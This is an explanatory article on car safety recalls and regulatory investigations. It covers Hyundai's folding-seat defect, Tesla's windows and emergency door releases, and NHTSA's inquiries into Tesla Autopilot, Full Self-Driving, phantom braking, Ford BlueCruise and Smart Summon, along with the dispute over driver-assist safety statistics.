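Hyundai had been investigating the seats for four months. The chronology in its April filing begins on 4 November 2025, when its North American safety office opened an investigation after three reports about the third row. On 18 December, the Korean parent company told the office about two third-row incidents in Korea. It also said its engineers had already examined earlier reports about the second row and judged the risk to occupants to be low. They had relied on the anti-pinch logic and on estimates of injury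 severity from tests, using the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (usually fatal).

That judgment depended on the logic detecting a person and on any squeeze being mild. Hyundai later said the defect arose because the logic might not detect contact in certain situations. The severity estimate is harder to assess because Hyundai didn't describe the tests in the filing. If the tests measured only squeezes that ended when the logic reacted, the results would not apply to a seat that kept folding. Nobody outside the company can check whether the tests included anything the size of a toddler.

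The American office widened its inquiry to the second row instead of simply accepting the Korean assessment. In January a Hyundai laboratory in Michigan began comparing the seats with those of competitors, and it expected to finish in late March. Hyundai learned of the death on 9 March and decided on a recall three days later, before it understood how the accident had happened. The engineering evidence had barely changed since February, so the death evidently prompted the decision.

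By then Hyundai had claims from 17 vehicles, dating back to 15 August 2025. Seven claims concerned the third row, including the death, and 13 concerned the second row, including four minor injuries; some vehicles had claims about both rows. Seventeen vehicles out of 61,097 is about one in 3,600, but that rate may understate the danger, because the cars were at most ten months old and a seat that folds onto an adult's leg may also fold onto a child's chest.

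Some owners had also complained to NHTSA. Consumer Reports found a December 2025 complaint that someone had accidentally bumped the folding button while a passenger was settling into the second row. The seat folded forward and pinned her against the front seat. In another incident that month, a folding seat caught someone against the doorframe as they were getting out. The owner said a dealer had told them no sensor would stop the seat, which contradicts Hyundai's account of the anti-pinch logic.

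These complaints involve assumptions about both behaviour and perception. A brief press of a one-touch button triggers the seat's whole movement, which is safe only if the person pressing it intends to and knows that the seat is clear. Hyundai wrote only that somebody has to activate the seats with a switch in the filing's field for warnings that might alert an owner to the defect, but this gives no warning to a passenger who leans on the button by accident.

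Regulators abroad described the cause more bluntly than Hyundai did. South Korea's transport ministry blamed "inadequate software design" in the seat controllers, according to Claims Journal's *Hyundai Recalling 58K Palisades in South Korea Due To Automatic Seat Problem* (2026), which also reports two injuries there, in October and December 2025. An Australian government notice for 2,242 vehicles, *Hyundai Motor Company*, calls it a "software issue", which could mean a programming error or a bad specification. Edmunds called the accident a malfunction. The Korean wording fits the evidence best because dealers repaired the cars without replacing any part of the seats.

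### What the new seat software changed

Hyundai lists the changes in *Recall 296 Information and Implementation Plan*:

- The fold-flat function works only with the tailgate open.
- The touchscreen can no longer fold the seats.
- The switches that fold the seats work only while somebody holds them down.
- Tilting a second-row seat forward also requires holding the button, and so does part of its return.
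- The detection logic is new.

Only the last item makes the seat better at detecting a person. The others restrict who can start the movement and how, much as the power-window rules did with the key and pull-up switches. These restrictions should prevent most accidents like the one with the bumped button, since a passenger who brushes against a switch doesn't hold it down.

They offer less protection when an adult means to fold the seat and doesn't see a child. The open tailgate makes it more likely that the adult is standing behind the car, but from there the third-row seatback may completely hide a two-year-old. The child's safety then depends on the new detection logic, and Hyundai has not published the force at which it reacts or how far the seat moves afterwards.

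The case therefore belongs under both perception and behaviour. The remedy addresses both, so it doesn't show which is the main class. The hazard was knowable from at least August 2025, when the first claim arrived and Hyundai was still building the cars.

### The same assumption in other cars

Hyundai's sister company Kia learned of the recall on 13 March. Three days later, its headquarters confirmed that the second-row seats in the 2027 Telluride Hybrid used "substantially similar" logic, according to Kia's *2027MY Telluride Hybrid Power Second-Row Seat Assembly Basis of Safety Defect Determination* (2026). Kia had no reports of accidents or injuries but decided to recall the vehicles the same day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V173* (2026) covers 568 vehicles, all built in the previous six weeks, with controllers from the same supplier as Hyundai's.

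The Ohio death led Cadillac, a General Motors brand, to check its own seats, and it found a similar fault. Kalmowitz (2026), in *Cadillac Recalls Every Vistiq After Internal Investigation*, reported in July that Cadillac had no permanent remedy yet and that dealers would disable the folding motors in the meantime. In September, Hyundai recalled a second model, the Ioniq 9, because its second-row power seats might not always detect someone sitting in them, according to KIRO 7's *Recall alert* (2026).

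Two unrelated makers had sold seats with much the same weakness, so more than one team had made the false assumption. The federal rule for power windows doesn't cover seats, and Hyundai left the filing's fields for federal standards blank. No regulator had given these companies a limit on how hard a folding seat may press on a person.

### Tesla's windows: a failure found by testing

Tesla discovered its window problem without any report from an owner. Between 19 and 23 August 2022, technicians checking whether production cars still met the rules found that the windows reacted inconsistently when something was in the way. They then tested several cars of each model with different window positions, gap sizes and spring stiffnesses. On 12 September, Tesla concluded that the results were outside the federal limits with some test rods and spring forces. A window might squeeze too hard before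 reversing, or not back away far enough.

Tesla decided on a recall 24 days after its first test. Hyundai, which had injury reports, took 128 days to decide after opening its investigation. Tesla's task was easier because the federal test for reversing windows has a clear pass or fail, whereas Hyundai's engineers had to decide for themselves what counted as low risk.

Tesla knew of no injuries, warranty claims or complaints about the fault, although it had been building some of the affected cars since July 2017. This is only weak evidence that the windows were harmless. The recalled Teslas make up roughly 0.4% of American vehicles, so their share of the 1,955 injuries in NHTSA's 2009 annual estimate would be about eight a year, mostly pinched fingers, which few people would report to a carmaker.

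The strict reversal test applies only to windows that can close without supervision. From 13 September, Tesla gave new cars stopgap software that limited the windows to closing under the ordinary rules, so the test no longer applied. The cars complied again, even if their windows still squeezed just as hard. A car with no automatic reversal could also meet the ordinary rules, so the recalled Teslas may have been safer than many cars that were not recalled.

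### Software updates as a remedy

A software remedy can reach owners quickly. Hyundai gave dealers an interim update on 13 March, the day after it decided on the recall, and began sending it to cars over the air six days later. The final version followed in early April. It also allowed dealers to sell 18,192 new cars they had in stock, according to Hyundai's *Recall Campaigns 296 & 297 Launch* (2026). Federal law prohibits the sale of a new car with an open recall. Installing the update took a mechanic about an hour.

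Tesla's permanent window update reached nearly every car. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 22V-702* (2024) lists 738,655 cars (67%) as repaired by the first quarter of 2023, 1,023,766 (93%) by the second, and 1,088,466 (more than 99%) by the third quarter of 2024, leaving about 8,300 unrepaired. The last few percent took more than a year, even though the update was free and owners didn't have to visit a workshop.

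A Palisade receives over-the-air updates only if its owner has an active subscription to Hyundai's Bluelink service; other owners have to go to a dealer. At the end of April, Hyundai's *Service Campaign 9D4* (2026) warned dealers that over-the-air updates might fail on certain Palisades built between May and November 2025 because their communication software was out of date. Those cars needed an update before they could reliably receive others over the air, and Hyundai planned to notify their owners by post in June.

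Software updates also make it harder to tell whether a device worked as designed. Hyundai's repair bulletin for mechanics, *BDC, Power Seat Unit (PSU) & AVN Software Update* (2026), lists eight earlier versions of the third-row seat controller's software, for a model less than a year old. An investigator has to establish which version a car was running at the time of an accident, because an update a week later may change how the seat behaves.

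Completion figures count how many vehicles received the fix and don't measure how many injuries it prevented. Tesla's update had to meet a federal test, so NHTSA or anyone with the right equipment can check whether it works. For the Palisade, the public has only Hyundai's description of the new operating logic. Software can restrict what a motor does, but it can't make a seat lighter or add a missing door handle.

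### Doors that need electricity

An ordinary car door handle is mechanically linked to the latch. In a Tesla, the occupant presses a button and an electric mechanism opens the door. If a crash cuts the power, the button does not work, and the occupant must find a separate mechanical release.

In the 2022 Model 3, the mechanical release on each front door is a small unlabelled lever in front of the window switches, which the occupant pulls up. The rear doors have no mechanical release, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). The owner's manual shows where the lever is, but includes a caution to use it only when the car has no power or when otherwise necessary. A driver who follows this advice may never have touched the lever before an emergency, and passengers seldom read the manual.

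Kevin Clouse, a Tesla owner in Georgia, crashed his Model 3 in 2023, and the doors would not open. In a complaint to NHTSA, quoted in *Tesla faces NHTSA probe over Model 3 emergency door handles* (Hull, 2025), he said he didn't know where the release was. He climbed into the back while the interior was burning and kicked out a window.

Bloomberg found at least 15 deaths over about a decade, in a dozen incidents in which occupants or rescuers couldn't open the doors of a Tesla that had crashed and caught fire. Some of these people might have died anyway, and Bloomberg didn't compare its count with deaths in cars that have ordinary handles. But the cases in which people survived the impact and then died in the fire are strong evidence that the doors mattered. In September 2025 NHTSA also opened an investigation into the Model Y after reports of children stuck inside, without a crash, when the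 car's 12-volt battery died.

Tesla gave the front doors a manual lever because it had foreseen that the power might fail. Its false assumption there was about behaviour, that a frightened person in a smoke-filled car would find an unfamiliar, unmarked control. For the rear doors, the false assumption was about the car's state, that it would have power, because without power nothing on the door itself can open it from inside. Bloomberg also reported that people raised safety concerns with Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, during the Model 3's development, and that he insisted on electric doors with manual releases as the backup. If so, Tesla knew of the hazard before it sold the first Model 3.

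### China's recall and its critics

On 21 August 2026, Tesla and eight other makers announced recalls of about 4.3 million vehicles in China because their doors might be hard to open in an emergency. Tesla's share was 2.98 million, according to The National's *Tesla begins record vehicle recall in China over hidden door handles*, and Xiaomi's was about 390,000. Tesla said people might struggle to identify the mechanical releases after a severe collision and an electrical failure.

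Tesla's remedy is to add labels showing where the releases are and new software that will lower the windows automatically after a crash. The labels should help with Clouse's problem if there is enough light to read them. Open windows let rescuers reach in and give people another way out, including those beside a door with no release, but a small child strapped into a seat can't climb out. Lowering the windows also takes electricity, so the software has to act before the power fails.

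Michael Brooks, the head of the Center for Auto Safety, told Bloomberg that the remedy doesn't go far enough. In Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls 3 Million EVs in China Over Door Handle Safety*, he argues that the real problem is having separate electric and mechanical controls, and that a single handle should work both. A frightened person would then reach for the handle they use every day. Brooks is probably right that a single handle is safer, since a label only helps people who notice and understand it. The argument for China's approach is speed. Nobody could refit three million cars with new handles in a few months, while labels and software are cheap and don't rule out a better repair later.

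China has gone further with new cars. Earlier in 2026 it became the first country to ban concealed door handles on electric vehicles, effective from 2027. The ban followed fiery crashes involving Xiaomi cars. In one, which Chinese state media reported in October 2025, the driver of an SU7 sedan died after passers-by could not open the doors. Labels inside the car would not have helped the passers-by, which is a good reason to regulate the outside handles too.

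### Why the American petition failed

Clouse had asked NHTSA in November 2025 to investigate the releases in the 2022 Model 3. The agency denied his petition, DP25002, on 22 July 2026, a month before the Chinese recall. In its summary of the decision, NHTSA acknowledged that a concealed or hard-to-find release could trap people and lead to severe injury or death. It denied the petition largely because it had found only one complaint, Clouse's own, about the roughly 179,000 cars covered.

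The petition covered too few cars for a count of complaints to reveal much. Bloomberg's dozen incidents were spread over a decade and several million Teslas. At that rate, 179,000 cars would probably have had fewer than one, so a single complaint is about what one would expect even if the hazard were real. China's regulator dealt with four Tesla models and eight other makers together, which made the same weakness much easier to see.

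Clouse also argued that the release broke the federal standard for door locks and latches, FMVSS 206. The standard exists mainly to keep doors shut in a crash so that people aren't thrown out. It has no requirements for the labelling or position of an emergency release, so a door can comply and still trap people inside. Federal rules had a similar gap for power-window switches before 2004.

The two regulators also had different decisions to make. NHTSA had to decide whether the evidence pointed to a likely safety defect in one model year, which could have led to a full investigation and perhaps a forced recall. The Chinese recalls required much less of the makers, and it is easier to call a design defective when the remedy is small. Leapmotor, one of those makers, said its upgrade involved only a warning label and the software that controls the windows.

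The regulators disagree less about the design than their decisions suggest. Neither has required Tesla to fit new handles to existing cars, and both regard new rules as the way to change the design. The day it closed Clouse's case, NHTSA noted that it had granted another petition, for a federal standard requiring an obvious way out of every vehicle. But the agency has only begun that process and may decide against a rule, whereas China has already set a date. A new standard would normally apply only to new cars. Brooks said a recall like China's could follow for cars already on American roads, but as of late August no carmaker had told NHTSA it planned one.

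## Defect investigations and crash reports: driver-assist systems

A car with driver assist records much of what it does, sometimes on video, and NHTSA can order the maker to hand over these records. Its defect investigations can therefore draw on much more evidence than a petition like Clouse's, which rested on a single complaint. Investigators normally begin with a preliminary evaluation and, if they are concerned enough, upgrade it to an engineering analysis. If the agency then finds a defect and the maker won't recall the cars, a panel considers whether to force a recall, as Marquette explains in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* (2026).

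### How the driver and the system share the work

SAE International, an engineers' association, ranks driving automation in levels. A Level 2 system can steer and control the car's speed at the same time, typically keeping the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. The driver has to stay fully engaged, watching for whatever the system might miss, such as a fire engine parked across the lane, and taking over when necessary. The specification covers only part of the driving, so safety depends on the assumption that a driver with very little to do will keep watching the road and react within a second or two.

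Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, a maker must report a crash on a public road if a Level 2 system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had one of these consequences:

- somebody died or went to hospital;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, a cyclist or another person outside a car;
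- an airbag went off.

The maker must report a crash within five days of hearing about it, whether from the car itself, a lawsuit or a news story, even if it hasn't yet verified the facts. The 30-second window matters because a driver who brakes or grabs the wheel at the last moment may switch the system off before the impact. The 2025 amendment eased some reporting duties but kept the basic structure, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. A driver-assist crash is not reportable if the only consequence is that a car has to be towed.

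A manufacturer may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the system's version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. An outsider would need these parts to tell a specification failure from a malfunction. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash on Route 55 in New Jersey that killed a man. Tesla's data showed that driver assist was engaged, but Tesla redacted the details, so the public does not know what the system did.

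### What NHTSA found in 956 Autopilot crashes

In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles, according to AutoInformed. The Teslas were using Autopilot, which combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with a lane-keeping function called Autosteer. The agency upgraded the inquiry in June 2022, numbered it EA22-002 and closed it in April 2024.

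NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes how investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For the 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, they studied video, data logs and the recorders that save a car's speed and braking before an impact. For the 510 from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts, with video and logs for some. They also drove the cars, consulted specialists in human behaviour and sent questions to other carmakers.

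| How NHTSA classed the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip and left its lane | 145 | 0 |
| Driver seems to have switched off Autosteer without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta, a different Tesla system | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
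| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. It set aside the other 489, which included more than half of the fatal crashes, so a raw count of deaths in alleged Autopilot crashes would have been badly misleading.

The 13 fatal frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) also reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role, presumably the same 13. Foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but could have predicted, such as a driver looking away because the car seems to need no supervision.

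The strongest evidence of inattention is how long the drivers could have seen what they hit. Investigators could measure this for 109 of the frontal crashes:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Five seconds is a long time on a road. At 70 mph a car covers 31.3 metres a second. Assume that an attentive driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road:

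stopping distance = 31.3 × 1.5 + 31.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 117 metres

At 70 mph, the car would cover its stopping distance in about 3.7 seconds if nobody braked. So a driver who could see a stationary lorry five seconds ahead could stop about 40 metres short of it. With only two seconds, the driver would still hit it, but at 62 mph instead of 70, with about a fifth less energy.

In 135 crashes for which investigators could establish the driver's response, 82% of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

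These figures cover only drivers who crashed, not those who noticed the lorry and braked. They also include no comparison group of people driving the same roads without Autopilot, some of whom also look at their phones. The investigation therefore can't establish that Autopilot made drivers less attentive. It does establish that Autopilot could stay on for many seconds while nobody was watching the road, and that its warnings did not prevent this.

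The other two groups of crashes involved different assumptions. In the 111 cases of accidental override, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed without steering itself. Investigators studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the override. The design depended on drivers noticing which function was still working, an assumption about behaviour. In the 145 low-traction cases, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road. Tesla advised against using Autopilot in such conditions but let drivers switch it on anyway, so the design depended on a good road surface, an assumption about state.

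### Why hands on the wheel did not measure attention

Autopilot monitored drivers mainly by sensing the slight twisting force that hands exert on a steering wheel. If it detected no force for a while, it displayed a warning, then escalated if the driver still didn't respond. Steering force is a proxy for attention, just as motor current in a power window is a proxy for a hand in the way. The sensor can't distinguish an attentive driver from one who rests a hand on the wheel while reading a message. An attentive driver with a very light grip may get a warning, which teaches the driver to nudge the wheel but doesn't make them watch the road more closely.

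According to NHTSA, drivers crashed while meeting Tesla's own criteria for driver engagement, so the monitoring worked as specified and the specification was inadequate. The agency found crashes in which drivers reacted late or not at all in every generation of Tesla's hardware, so broken parts are also an unlikely explanation.

After comparing Tesla with other makers, NHTSA called it an industry outlier because it combined weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere. In the other Level 2 systems it tested, drivers could adjust the steering by hand, and lane-keeping paused and then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched Autosteer off, which gives drivers who want to keep the system on a reason not to steer. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver isn't in control, while other makers use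 words such as "assist".

Tesla's defence is that it warns owners the system cannot drive itself and they must be ready to intervene at all times (Associated Press, 2024). But by 2023 NHTSA knew of hundreds of crashes in which drivers had apparently not been ready.

### The Autopilot recall and the follow-up query

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car it had built with Autosteer, 2,031,220 in all, and put the share with the defect at 100% in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). It did not agree with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek (2024), but agreed to add warnings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides the remedy into five parts:

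- An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. With this setting, an accidental override cancels the cruise control as well, so the car slows noticeably.
- Away from highways, the car demands more attention as it approaches traffic lights and stop signs.
- The car monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot starts.
- A driver who repeatedly ignores warnings loses Autopilot for a week.
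- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the warnings are larger and higher on the screen.

All five concern the driver, so behaviour is the main class. None deals directly with slippery roads, though Tesla separately released an update to reduce crashes on wet surfaces. NHTSA asked why the recall had not included that update.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, as repaired with the new software. It is much less clear whether the repair worked. The agency opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to check this on the same day it closed EA22-002. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal, six involved low traction, and five involved an accidental override.

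In the last year of the original review, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these types, or about 18 a month. The 20 crashes counted in a little over four months after the recall average about five a month. This drop is weak evidence of improvement because the count was preliminary, reports arrive late, and the agency had not published how many miles the repaired cars had driven. The mix of crashes was almost identical before and after the recall, with 45% frontal in both periods. If the remedy had been much better at preventing one type than another, the mix should have changed, although 20 crashes are too few to prove anything either way.

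When NHTSA engineers covered the cabin camera in tests, they could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began, so any improvement in timing would have to come from the camera. On cars already sold, the one-pull setting was off unless the owner turned it on in a menu, and a driver could switch it back while driving. Tesla had also since changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows activation. As of late 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to the query.

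### Cameras that don't detect their own blindness

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's more ambitious system. It also makes turns and responds to traffic lights, but the version sold to owners is still Level 2. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies entirely on cameras. Low sun, fog or dust can blind a camera, so Tesla added software meant to detect when the view had deteriorated and alert the driver.

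A driver-assist system has to recognise when visibility is too poor for its camera. If it detects no car, the road may be empty, or there may be a car that the camera can't make out. If the software treats both cases the same, it will drive into fog as it would down a clear road. The driver is supposed to step in, but can do so only after realising that something is wrong.

The timing of a warning matters as much as the warning itself. By the earlier calculation, a driver at 70 mph needs about 3.7 seconds' warning to stop short of a stationary obstacle. If the alert sounds one second before impact, the car hits the obstacle before the driver's foot reaches the brake.

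NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26-002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, including the fatal one, and six more that might be related. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In several of them, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

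Tesla began working on better detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's analysis, the improved software might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told the agency that gaps in its data labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

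Drivers need an alert when the camera can't see well, because a person's eyes and a camera don't fail in the same conditions. An attentive driver can see thick fog without an alert, and should slow down whatever the software does. But glare that washes out the camera's image may only make the driver squint, so the road still looks fine to the one person who could take over. Owners have also heard assurances that the system works in poor visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes Tesla's statement on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks Tesla whether they are accurate.

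In the same letter, dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked why Tesla had made the "FSD Degraded" alert less conspicuous in 2024 by changing it from red to yellow and removing the chime. The agency also asked for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that Tesla had removed the radar against its own engineers' advice. If that is correct, the company knew of the hazard before it sold the cars.

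The failure is one of perception, and behind it is a false assumption that drivers would compensate for a weakness they had not been told about in time. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding since. Electrek says an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so this one could run until September 2027.

### A feature that rolled through stop signs on purpose

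In the glare cases, everybody agrees that the car should have seen the vehicle ahead. The "rolling stop" was different because Tesla wanted the car to do what it did. Lambert traces the feature to the first release of FSD Beta, the test version of Full Self-Driving, in October 2020. It let a car pass through a junction where every approach has a stop sign without coming to a halt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* lists the conditions that Tesla had written into it:

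- the driver had enabled the feature in the settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Drivers enabled Tesla's rolling-stop feature by choosing the "Average" or "Assertive" driving profile, which came with a notice that the car might perform rolling stops, according to The Drive. NHTSA met with Tesla to discuss the feature on 10 January 2022. By the end of the month, Tesla had recalled 53,822 cars to disable the feature through an update.

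Musk replied that there had been "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022). His argument has some force, since human drivers often roll through stop signs and Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* records no known crashes or injuries. At 5.6 mph, a car can also stop in about half a metre once the brakes act.

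But several of the conditions depend on what the car detects, so they don't account for a pedestrian the cameras miss. Most states require a full stop whether or not the driver thinks anyone is there, and stopping gives the driver and any pedestrian another moment to notice each other. Tesla had replaced a protection that worked without sensors with one that relied on them, much as the makers of the Tokyo revolving door had done when they made it heavier.

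The feature is the clearest example of a wrong objective because the maker described the behaviour as intended in its own filing. It is a hazard and not a specification failure, since nobody is known to have been hurt. Intent is rarely documented this well. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, from the following year, covers Tesla's recall of FSD Beta over manoeuvres that could break local traffic laws or customs, such as driving straight on from a turn-only lane. Tesla reported no cause, so the engineers may have wanted the car to do this, or the car may have misread the lane markings. NHTSA is also investigating 58 incidents in which cars using FSD broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights or crossing into opposing lanes.

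### Braking for nothing, and not braking for a parked car

A driver-assist system has to decide whether a dark patch on the road is a shadow or an obstacle. Let *p* be the probability that the obstacle is real. Braking is worthwhile if

p × (harm of hitting it) > (1 − p) × (harm of braking for nothing)

If hitting a stopped car at speed is a thousand times worse than braking for a shadow, the system should brake whenever the probability that an obstacle is real exceeds about 0.1%. Nearly all of its braking could then be for false alarms. Drivers would hate that, and some would switch the system off. A higher threshold gives a smoother ride but misses more real obstacles.

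In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into unneeded braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts reports about 25,900 of these cars, or about one in 27. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface and nothing ahead. Some of the complaint data matched Tesla's change from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

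NHTSA found no collisions. The gap between cars can explain why. If the car behind copies the braking 1.5 seconds late, the gap shrinks by 1.5 seconds times the drop in speed, or about 13 metres for a drop of 20 mph (8.9 metres a second). A driver who keeps a two-second gap at 70 mph is 63 metres back and hardly affected, but a tailgater 10 metres back would hit the Tesla. With this many events, the absence of crashes is good evidence that the usual event was mild, though a driver whose car was hit from behind might not have blamed the software.

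Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022. The number of incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, and NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without a recall. NHTSA has not published any findings on whether the changes made the system miss more real obstacles. In its July letter about FSD, the agency asked Tesla whether updates that reduced false braking in poor visibility had made the system miss more real hazards.

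Ford's BlueCruise shows the danger of reducing false detections by not responding to some real obstacles. The system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways while a camera checks that they are watching the road. In February and March 2024, two Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, and three people died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, found that partial automation was engaged in both cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration upgraded its own inquiry in January 2025, covering about 129,000 cars. It reported that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or more, to avoid false detections at long range.

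At highway speed, avoiding a stopped car in the lane was entirely the driver's responsibility. The specification made this clear, at least to Ford's engineers, and this limitation made monitoring the driver far more important. A camera aimed at the face measures attention better than a steering-wheel sensor does, but it is still an indirect measure. Tracking where drivers look also doesn't measure whether they are fit to drive, and police accused the Philadelphia driver of driving drunk. Independent groups now test and rate such safeguards on tracks.

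### The remote-parking inquiry

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon lets an owner call the car across a car park with a phone. Tesla classes it as a Level 2 system, supervised by the person holding the phone. NHTSA opened an investigation into it in January 2025 and closed it in April 2026. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, and no injuries among about 2.6 million cars.

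The agency knew how many times people had used the feature, which is an unusually good measure of exposure. It reported only "millions" of sessions, but even two million would mean fewer than one known incident per 12,000 sessions. Most of the crashes involved parking gates, neighbouring cars and short posts, often in the first moments of a session. The app did not show the user everything around the car, so the design required people to supervise the car without the view they needed.

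In two cases, snow covered the forward cameras and the car drove into a parked vehicle. The software didn't detect the blockage, and the users didn't press stop, although the blocked image was visible in the app. The glare investigation involved the same weakness, but there a pedestrian was killed, whereas here parked cars were dented, mostly because of the difference in speed. Tesla sent out six updates, and NHTSA closed the investigation because incidents were rare and minor.

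Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* notes that Tesla had reported none of these crashes under the Standing General Order when the inquiry opened. NHTSA found no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians, so the crashes would not meet the order's current threshold for a Level 2 system, and the lack of reports probably isn't evidence of concealment. Mandatory crash reporting can therefore miss an entire class of failure if the early cases are mild.

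### Whether assisted driving is safer per mile

Tesla generally responds that these cases are exceptions in an excellent record. Its finance chief reportedly said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Musk has displayed a chart with a claimed 85% reduction in crashes. If assisted driving really prevented most crashes, restricting it because of nine collisions in fog and glare could lead to more deaths.

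In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged the figures in a letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026) and based largely on a Reuters investigation. They made four objections:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, then compared them with federal figures for crashes after which somebody towed a vehicle away, many of which are milder.
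- It compared its cars with all the vehicles on American roads, which are older on average and have fewer safety features.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system had been on within the last five seconds, whereas the federal order uses 30.
- It relied on automatic reports from the cars, which may never arrive if the crash destroys the antenna or there is no signal.

The first objection, that the comparison uses a different definition of a crash for each fleet, is the easiest to quantify. In a hypothetical example, two identical fleets drive the same distance, and each has 1,000 crashes that end with a tow truck, 500 of which also set off an airbag. Counting only the airbag crashes for one fleet and all the tow-truck crashes for the other makes the first look twice as safe. This error always favours the fleet with the narrower definition. Federal data on airbag crashes were available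 for a fairer comparison.

The senators also want makers to disclose the type of road. Suppose that, with or without assistance, cars have one crash per million miles on highways and four on city streets. If 90% of assisted miles and 40% of unassisted miles are on highways, the overall rates would be 1.3 crashes per million miles with assistance and 2.8 without it. Assistance would appear to cut the risk by more than half even though it had no effect, so a fair comparison has to separate highways from city streets.

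EA22-002 had already found problems with Tesla's automatic crash reports. Tesla mostly received data when an airbag or a similar device had deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes that the car had never reported to Tesla. But comparisons between makers can be biased against Tesla too, because most other makers learn of a crash only when a customer files a claim, and so may report fewer. The agency therefore did not rely on simply comparing makers' crash counts.

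The objections mean that nobody outside Tesla can tell whether FSD is safer than an ordinary driver, or by how much. They don't show that it is more dangerous. A good average safety record wouldn't rule out a defect either. A system could prevent many rear-end collisions in clear weather and still drive into people when the sun is low, and fixing that defect needn't make it worse at preventing rear-end collisions.

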